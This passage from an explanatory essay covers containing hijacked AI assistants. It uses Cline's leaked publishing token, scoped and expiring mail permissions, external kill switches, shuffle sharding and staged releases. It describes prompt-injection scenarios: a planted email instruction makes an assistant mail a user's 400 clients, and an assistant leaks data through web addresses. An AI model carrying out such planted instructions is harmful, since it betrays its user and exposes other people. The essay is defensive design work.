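Expiry limits how long a stolen credential remains useful. If the anonymous message to Khan was genuine, someone already held Cline's token a week before the attack, so a token that expired after a day would have stopped working by 17 February. Cline had adopted short-lived credentials for its regular releases but, as Plate points out, it apparently never disabled publishing with the old, long-lived tokens.

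The same principles apply to the accounts an assistant uses. Maria's assistant could have lasting permission to read her mail and separate permission to answer clients who have recently written to her. It would get permission to write to all 400 only when she requests a mailing, and that permission could cover only the text she approved and expire after an hour. The stranger's planted instruction would then fail even if the assistant followed it, because the software would block the messages.

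Making a permission expire gives less protection against an instruction that can wait. A hostile email might sit in Maria's inbox until she next sends a newsletter and the broader permission becomes active. If the permission were tied to the approved text, it would not cover a different message, which would need a new approval.

### Stopping the sending but not the reading

Separate permissions also let an operator shut off one ability at a time. If reading and sending use different tokens, the operator can revoke every sending token during an attack, and the assistant can still search mail and draft replies.

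The switch has to run on a server the assistant can't control, and it has to take effect quickly. In the earlier example of 10 million hijacked accounts that each send 20 messages a day, almost 700,000 messages would be sent during a five-minute delay. The operator should also confirm that the revoked tokens no longer work. If Cline had tested its old publishing token on 9 February, it would have found its mistake eight days before the attack.

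Messages still queued when sending stops will restart the attack if the software automatically delivers them when sending resumes. The operator could delete messages created during the attack or ask each user to approve their own.

An assistant limited to reading can still leak private information if it can open any web address, because it can put that information into the address it requests, where the site's owner will receive it. A safer reading mode would let the assistant read the user's stored mail and files but block new web pages. The operator may have to shut down the whole service if it suspects that the assistant's answers are compromised too.

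### Dividing customers among servers

Operators can also limit a failure by dividing customers into groups that use different servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method with an example of eight servers. If all customers share all eight, one customer whose requests crash servers can bring down the whole service, because each failed server's work, including the harmful requests, moves to the others.

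If the operator instead divides the servers into four fixed pairs and assigns a quarter of the customers to each, the bad customer can crash only one pair, which affects 25% of customers.

Shuffle sharding assigns each customer to a pair of servers, and the pairs can overlap. One customer might use servers 1 and 4, another 1 and 8, and a third 2 and 6. Eight servers form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 different pairs. Suppose the operator spreads customers evenly across these pairs and a customer on servers 1 and 4 crashes both. The other customers then divide as follows.

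| Servers shared with the bad customer | Pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% | Lose service |
| One | 12 | 42.9% | Can use their other server |
| Neither | 15 | 53.6% | None |

The share of customers that loses service falls from 25% to about 3.6%, with the same number of servers. With 2,800 customers, 100 lose service instead of 700, including the bad customer in both cases. The 42.9% keep their service only if their software tries the second server when the first fails and that server has room for the extra work.

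The share of customers that a failure can affect falls quickly as servers are added. AWS's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to websites, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers. There are about 730 billion possible combinations, so AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

### Why shuffle sharding does not contain a hijack

Shuffle sharding works only if the problem stays on the bad customer's servers. If all eight servers run the same compromised model or system prompt, every pair is compromised and every customer is exposed. Adding servers doesn't help, because each new one runs the same model or prompt. Isolation failures on agent platforms have a similar effect when they let someone attacking one customer reach something that many agents share.

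Even when an attacker controls only servers 1 and 4, shuffle sharding can expose more people than fixed pairs. If a server crashes, the customer's software tries the other one, but a hijacked server returns an answer that looks normal, so the software doesn't try again. This puts every customer who uses server 1 or 4 at risk. Those are the customers on 13 of the 28 pairs, or 46%, compared with 25% under fixed pairs.

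The total number of harmful answers could be the same in both cases. If customers divide their requests equally between their two servers, a quarter of all requests reach the hijacked pair. But shuffle sharding spreads those requests across more customers. This makes little difference if the harm builds up slowly, as with biased advice, but it matters a lot if one malicious link is enough to cause harm.

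An operator that is more worried about hijacking than crashes should therefore prefer fixed groups, each with its own credentials, stored data and copy of the system prompt. It should also update the groups at different times, because otherwise a single bad edit would still reach them all.

### What these limits cost

Staged release also delays security fixes. In the four-day schedule, 9.9 million installations wait on the first day, 9 million on the second and 5 million on the third, for a total of 23.9 million installation-days without the fix. If attackers compromise 0.01% of unprotected installations a day, the delay leads to about 2,400 compromised installations, or about 24,000 if the rate is 0.1%.

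To compare this with the benefit of staging, suppose that one release in 1,000 is harmful and that the operator always catches it in the first stage. Staging then spares 9.9 million installations once every 1,000 releases, an average of 9,900 per release. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, staging a security fix is worthwhile only when the attack rate is below about 0.04% a day, so it is worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

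For urgent fixes, shorter stages are a better compromise than releasing to everyone at once. An attacker would try to use such a fast route, and CrowdStrike's accident happened on one. With stages of an hour instead of a day, even the higher attack rate would produce only about 1,000 victims. An hour is probably enough to notice crashing computers, but it may be too short to notice an assistant that gives subtly bad advice.

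Fixed groups of servers protect better against hijacking than shuffle sharding does, but they cost more to run. Suppose the normal workload would fully occupy seven servers and the operator wants to survive the failure of any one. If all servers share the work, eight are enough. With fixed pairs, losing one server halves the pair's capacity (Conf42, 2021), so each server must be able to do its partner's work as well as its own, and the operator needs 14. Shuffle sharding avoids most of this expense because, in a set of eight, a failed server's customers have their second servers spread across the other seven.

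Narrow permissions reduce the usefulness of some agents much more than others. Cline's bug-sorting agent did not need to run arbitrary commands to read and label reports, so restricting it would barely have reduced its usefulness. But a coding assistant that can't run commands can't test the code it writes.

Maria's assistant is somewhere in between. Answering clients overnight may be one of the main reasons she uses it, and it could not do that if its permission to send mail expired every hour. A lasting permission to answer only people who had written to her that day would keep most of the benefit, and a hijacker could reach perhaps a dozen clients instead of 400.
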